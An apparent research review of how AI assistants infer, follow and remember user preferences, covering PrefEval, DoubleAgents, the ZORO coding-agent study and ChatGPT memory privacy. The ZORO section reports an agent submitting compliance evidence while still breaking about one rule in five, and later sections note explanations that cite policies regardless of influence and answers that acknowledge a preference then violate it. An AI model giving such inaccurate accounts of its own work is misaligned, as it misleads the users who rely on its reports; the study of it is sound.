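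Each user also has three preferences that never come up in her conversations, which the assistant is supposed to infer from the others. One user prefers street food to fine dining and quirky guesthouses to hotel chains, and she likes unconventional makeup. The model that built the benchmark concluded from this that she dislikes formulaic blockbusters and prefers independent films. Guo and colleagues checked that a person could reasonably draw each of these conclusions, but there is no real user to confirm them, and plenty of people who avoid hotel chains enjoy blockbusters. In a product, such a rule would look exactly like one based on something the user had said.

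*DoubleAgents* is more cautious. When a user edits a plan or an email, a model summarizes the change under the instruction "Do not infer motives." It is easier to record accurately what someone did than why. But in the prompt's example of a good summary, the user removed Tracy and Jack from an outreach plan and kept Tanya and Adam, "who are both faculty members", which hints at a motive. The user may want to invite faculty first, or may have had an unrelated reason to leave Tracy and Jack out. Omitting the motive also means that the model that later reads the log has to guess what the edit implies for the next plan.

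### Following a stated preference

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced an earlier benchmark, PrefEval, which tests whether an assistant still follows a preference after the conversation has turned to other topics. A user might say she doesn't like jazz, talk about other things, and then ask what to do in New Orleans. An assistant that has lost track of the preference will probably recommend jazz clubs.

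Accuracy fell from about 80% to below 30% with only five turns between the preference and the question, and it was close to zero after 300 turns. The researchers then added a sentence before the question that reminded the model to consider the user's preferences. These are the shares of answers that followed the preference on one topic, restaurants for travelers:

| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, with reminder |
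|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

After 10 turns, a general reminder that didn't repeat the preference raised Gemini's accuracy from 7% to 91%, so Gemini could clearly find the preference but didn't use it without the reminder. After 300 turns, the reminder helped only o1-preview, so the other two models probably could no longer find the preference at all. Retrieving the most similar earlier exchanges and adding them to the prompt worked best for most models.

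These models all date from 2024. Guo and colleagues tested newer ones, including GPT-5, and varied how the user reveals her preference. The user who dislikes the gym might say so in one sentence, or mention it while discussing something else. She might imply it through style, by wondering how people drag themselves onto a treadmill every day. Or she might reveal it through feedback over several sessions, first planning to try the gym, then admitting she can't stick with it, and later saying a dance class felt great. Learning from edits is closest to this last form, although the benchmark contains no edits.

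The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 rate each answer from 1 to 5 on awareness of the preference, fit with it, and helpfulness. The table shows the differences that were statistically significant on all three ratings, with about 37,000 tokens of conversation.

| How the user reveals the preference | GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| States it directly | best | best |
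| Mentions it in passing | worse than a direct statement | worse than a direct statement |
| Implies it through style | worse than both explicit forms | worse than a direct statement |
| Shows it through feedback | worse than both explicit forms | worse than a direct statement |

For Llama 3.3 70B and the large Qwen3 model, none of the differences met this standard. Guo and colleagues suggest that these models rarely use preferences when they write freely, so it hardly matters whether a preference is hinted at or stated. These results don't show that the models understood hints as well as statements.

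Longer conversations also lowered the ratings. The two GPT-5 models' ratings dropped significantly at each step from 2,000 to 37,000, 72,000 and 142,000 tokens. They dropped again when the total stayed at 142,000 tokens but most of the unrelated conversation came after the user's last remark about herself, so the distance between the preference and the question matters as well as the length. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratings dropped significantly up to 142,000 tokens, but moving the unrelated conversation to the end made no consistent difference.

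### What reminders, retrieval and memories changed

At 142,000 tokens, a reminder improved the GPT-5 models about as much as retrieval did and cost less. Retrieval worked best for the large Qwen3 model and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. At 247,000 tokens, retrieval worked best for the GPT-5 models too. The retrieval prompt also contained the reminder, so its advantage over the reminder alone comes from the five past turns it added.

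In a smaller experiment, Guo and colleagues compared those five turns with Mem0, the general memory system that also appeared in the TellOnce tests. Mem0 extracts facts from conversations, combines them and saves them for later. Both methods added their material after the full conversation of 142,000 tokens, and the large Qwen3 model wrote the answers. These are the ratings for awareness of the preference:

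| How the user reveals the preference | Five retrieved turns | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|
| States it directly | 4.45 | 4.48 |
| Implies it through style | 3.89 | 4.22 |
| Shows it through feedback | 3.70 | 4.29 |

When the user had stated her preference, the methods tied. Mem0's advantage grew as the preference became harder to infer, as we'd expect if it helps to infer a preference in advance and write it down. But GPT-5 mini processed the memories for Mem0, while the Qwen3 model that wrote the answer had to infer the preference from the retrieved turns, so part of the gain may come from using a better model for the inference. Guo and colleagues reported only the awareness ratings here, so we don't know whether the answers fit the preference better.

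Multiple-choice tests can make assistants look more attentive than they are. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose the right answer 56% of the time without seeing any conversation, compared with 25% for random guessing. For example, if a user dislikes the gym, three of the four options may be structured workouts, so the fourth, dance events, stands out. The researchers therefore prefer open-ended answers, but a model has to judge these. The model's ratings agreed well with a human judge's on 100 answers (a correlation of 0.88).

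As with Huang and colleagues' long conversations, these results apply less to systems that add the relevant rule to every prompt.

### Making an agent prove that it followed a rule

Ma and colleagues tested how often a coding agent follows rules already in its instructions file. They gave the agent nine substantial programming tasks under each of four conditions, for 36 sessions in total. Two software engineers then judged the code and conversation from each session without relying on the agent's own account. A rule counted as broken if the agent violated it even once.

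| Condition | Rules followed | Requested features completed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only in the instructions file | 51% | 64% |
| The agent also marks each step as done | 55% | 65% |
| The relevant rules also appear in the steps of the plan | 68% | 61% |
| The agent must also submit proof for each rule | 80% | 77% |

Moving a rule to the step where it applied helped, and requiring proof helped further. The differences in completed features weren't statistically significant. The full system, ZORO, used about four times as many tokens as ordinary coding with an agent. Each task ran only once per condition, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

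The gain was largest for rules about what the agent must do while it works, such as asking before it deletes something. Compliance with those rules rose from 35% to 87%, compared with a rise from 59% to 75% for rules about how the code should look. An agent can pick up code style from the existing files, but it can't learn from them that it should ask first. Many personal preferences are also missing from the material the agent works with. For example, nothing in an encyclopedia article shows that its reader wants bullet points.

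In the last condition, the agent couldn't finish a step without submitting evidence that it had followed the rules attached to it, yet the engineers found that it had broken one rule in five. Presumably it had submitted evidence for some of those broken rules. Ma and colleagues attribute many of the failures to gaps in the rules, which the agent followed "to the letter" without doing what their author meant. They also warn that trusting the evidence too much may give developers false confidence.

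### What people did with rules they could see

Before building ZORO, the researchers interviewed ten experienced programmers who used rules files. The programmers believed that their rules helped but had little idea which ones did. One said it was difficult to tell a good rule from a bad one. Reading the file did not show them how the agent had used the rules.

ZORO shows the rules next to each step of the agent's plan, and the developer decides how strictly to enforce each one. A rule can serve as a reminder, require evidence, or require a test that the agent runs. In the study with twelve developers, ten found the visible rules and evidence helpful, and ten used notes to revise at least one rule. The other two felt that their rules were already specific enough. Reviewing the evidence and refining rules were part of the study procedure, so the results show that people can use such controls,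 but not that they would do so unprompted.

Some developers stopped checking a rule because they had seen it work. Of the 77 rules they enforced in the first task, they enforced 56 again in the second. One explained that the agent had already shown it could follow the others. This is a sensible way to save effort if the agent is consistent, but one success is weak evidence that the agent will follow the rule in the next task.

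People who scheduled seminars with *DoubleAgents* similarly came to trust the system more over their two sessions. It has a panel of written policies that users can read, add to, edit and delete. It highlights the policies behind each proposed plan, and the user approves or changes the plan before the system acts. The panel starts with six policies written by the researchers, such as following up after two working days without a reply. Participants added others when simulated speakers raised new problems, such as requests for travel funding.

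Between the sessions, participants' average rating of how much they relied on the system rose from 4.90 to 5.75 out of 7 (p = .02). Their comfort with letting it draft emails rose from about 5.7 to nearly 6.8. They were much less comfortable letting it send emails without their approval, though this rating also rose, from about 3 to 4.3. Comfort hardly changed for emails asking a speaker to clarify something. One participant explained that the plan and the policies usually don't cover such emails.

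Some participants also planned to read less. One intended to check the summary of communications instead of each reply, and another skimmed the other features because the system flagged anything it wasn't sure about. In a separate test with 100 invented messages, the flagging tool was right 93% of the time, so users who rely on it will occasionally miss something. But the two organizers who used the system for real events kept editing their policies and templates, and one changed how often the system followed up and how formal it sounded. The researchers don't report how many learned preferences anyone read, corrected or deleted.

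The system also keeps the summaries of users' edits in a separate log, which it adds to later prompts. The paper describes the policy panel but doesn't mention a way for users to view or correct this log. So users can inspect the policies, but perhaps not the preferences the system learned from their edits, which they are least likely to know about.

### Memory controls in chat assistants

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can all save information about a user for later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes OpenAI's documentation of ChatGPT's memory. Users can ask the assistant to remember something, and it can also save details that might be useful later without being asked. Users can review, update or delete what it has saved. OpenAI says the assistant should remember things like preferences and recurring tasks, but not trivial or short-lived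 facts. It also says the assistant shouldn't save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks.

Dash and colleagues analyzed ChatGPT histories donated by 80 regular users in the United States and Europe. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memories for 65 of them. Only 84 of these memories (4%), from 25 users, came from messages containing a request such as "remember" or "forget". The researchers searched for particular words, so they may have missed requests phrased in other ways. Even so, ChatGPT saved almost all of the memories without being asked.

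In one study, 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what the user had said. This is encouraging, but a memory can match the conversation and still be wrong about the user, for example if she was asking on behalf of a friend.

These figures don't show how many people open the list of memories and correct it. A user who deletes an entry in the settings probably leaves no trace in the conversations the researchers searched. Interview studies such as *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) cover how people manage memories and whether they notice updates, but interviews are a poor way to measure how often people do either.

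People may also want controls other than deletion. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), a study of people who built chatbots for emotional support, one participant wanted the bot to keep every memory. Another suggested blocking some memories temporarily and reactivating them later, because people change and may change back. It would be useful to pause written rules in the same way, so that a user who wants short answers during a busy month doesn't have to delete her rule about detailed explanations and then teach it to the assistant again.

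### Private facts in the store

A system that saves preferences can easily save private facts too. Dash and colleagues found that 28% of the memories they studied contained personal data as European law defines it, and 7% contained data from the specially protected categories, most often about health. Health information appeared in the memories of 35% of participants. Psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure when making major career decisions, appeared in 52% of the memories. Such information could help an assistant give better advice, but the user might not want it stored permanently.

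GPT-4o sorted the memories into the legal categories. In a sample of 100, two human annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time, but with GPT-4o only 74% of the time on average. The 7% figure is therefore especially uncertain, because a few mistakes among the other memories could greatly inflate such a small category.

Dash and colleagues also trained models to predict what ChatGPT would save and to reword a question so that it reveals less about the user. More than 94% of the reworded questions prevented the system from linking sensitive information to the user. Rewording protects people before ChatGPT saves anything, but it also removes information that an assistant might use to adapt to them.

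The study covers facts from chats, but edits can reveal private facts too. The sample summary in *DoubleAgents* about an informal sign-off also records the email's recipient and topic, though the preference could have been saved without them. The recipient cannot see the log and may not know it exists. CIPHER's short phrases about style are safer for privacy, but they omit the situation, which the system may need to apply the rule correctly.

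### Whether a correction changes later behavior

The best evidence that corrections work is still the ZORO study, in which the agent correctly applied 12 of 13 rules after developers refined them, although there was no comparison group. One of the refined rules prohibited showing personal information to users. The agent had left out customer ID numbers because it treated them as personal information, so the developer added a list of what did and didn't count. Another participant found that his figures weren't loading because a rule contained the wrong path to a font file. In both cases the developer could see the rule next to its effect, which made it much easier to find what to change.

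In the *DoubleAgents* study, participants reported that their edits to greetings and phrasing carried over to later drafts. But before the second session, a researcher made sure that the system had incorporated each person's preferences from the first, so the study doesn't show whether edits would carry over without this help.

A correction can also fail because the same preference exists in more than one place. If a *DoubleAgents* user deletes a policy about following up quickly, the logged edits that led to it may remain, and so may old emails that show the same habit. Researchers could test for this by deleting only the rule and checking whether the behavior stops. Giampieri did something similar with coding rules and found that a stronger model followed the rule about money even without its text.

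### A rule is one influence among many

Giampieri's result also shows how a rule can be true, readable and followed, yet explain very little of an assistant's behavior. His tool compares results on coding tasks with and without a text, and the same comparison would measure a rule's influence on one user's assistant. If the assistant uses bullet points in 90% of a user's notes with the rule and in 85% without it, the rule accounts for only 5 percentage points. The user would see bullet points in her notes and a rule about them in the store, and would assume that the rule caused them. She might then delete the rule to get prose and find that little changes. ZORO's baseline can't give us this figure for its rules, because the agent's instructions file still contained them.

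Other instructions can affect a draft more than the ones the user sees. When *DoubleAgents* drafts an email, the model receives the email's goal, earlier messages to that speaker, sample emails from the user, the log of her past edits and the developers' instruction to "Try to use a casual tone." According to the published prompts, it doesn't receive the policies, which go to the model that plans the next step. A user who adds a policy about formal emails to professors may therefore affect the drafts only through the plan. Changing her sample emails would work better because the drafting model receives them directly.

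The explanations that accompany an output aren't a reliable guide either. *DoubleAgents* adds a short "Why this plan?" to each plan, and the prompt requires the model to mention how the policies influenced it, so the model will cite a policy even if it would have proposed the same plan without one. The system also sometimes highlights the wrong policies. PrefEval has a category for responses in which an assistant correctly acknowledges a preference and then recommends something that violates it. A user who reads only the acknowledgment would think the assistant had followed the preference.

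Questionnaires can't show whether a user has been misled in this way. *What should AI forget?* (2026), a study of controls over what an assistant remembers, asked participants how clear the state of the memory was and whether they understood why the system had saved something. The ZORO and *DoubleAgents* studies also rely largely on participants' own reports of their understanding. A stricter test would give a user her rules and a new request, and check whether she predicts the assistant's response better than someone who hasn't seen the rules. Neither the ZORO nor the *DoubleAgents* study included such a test.
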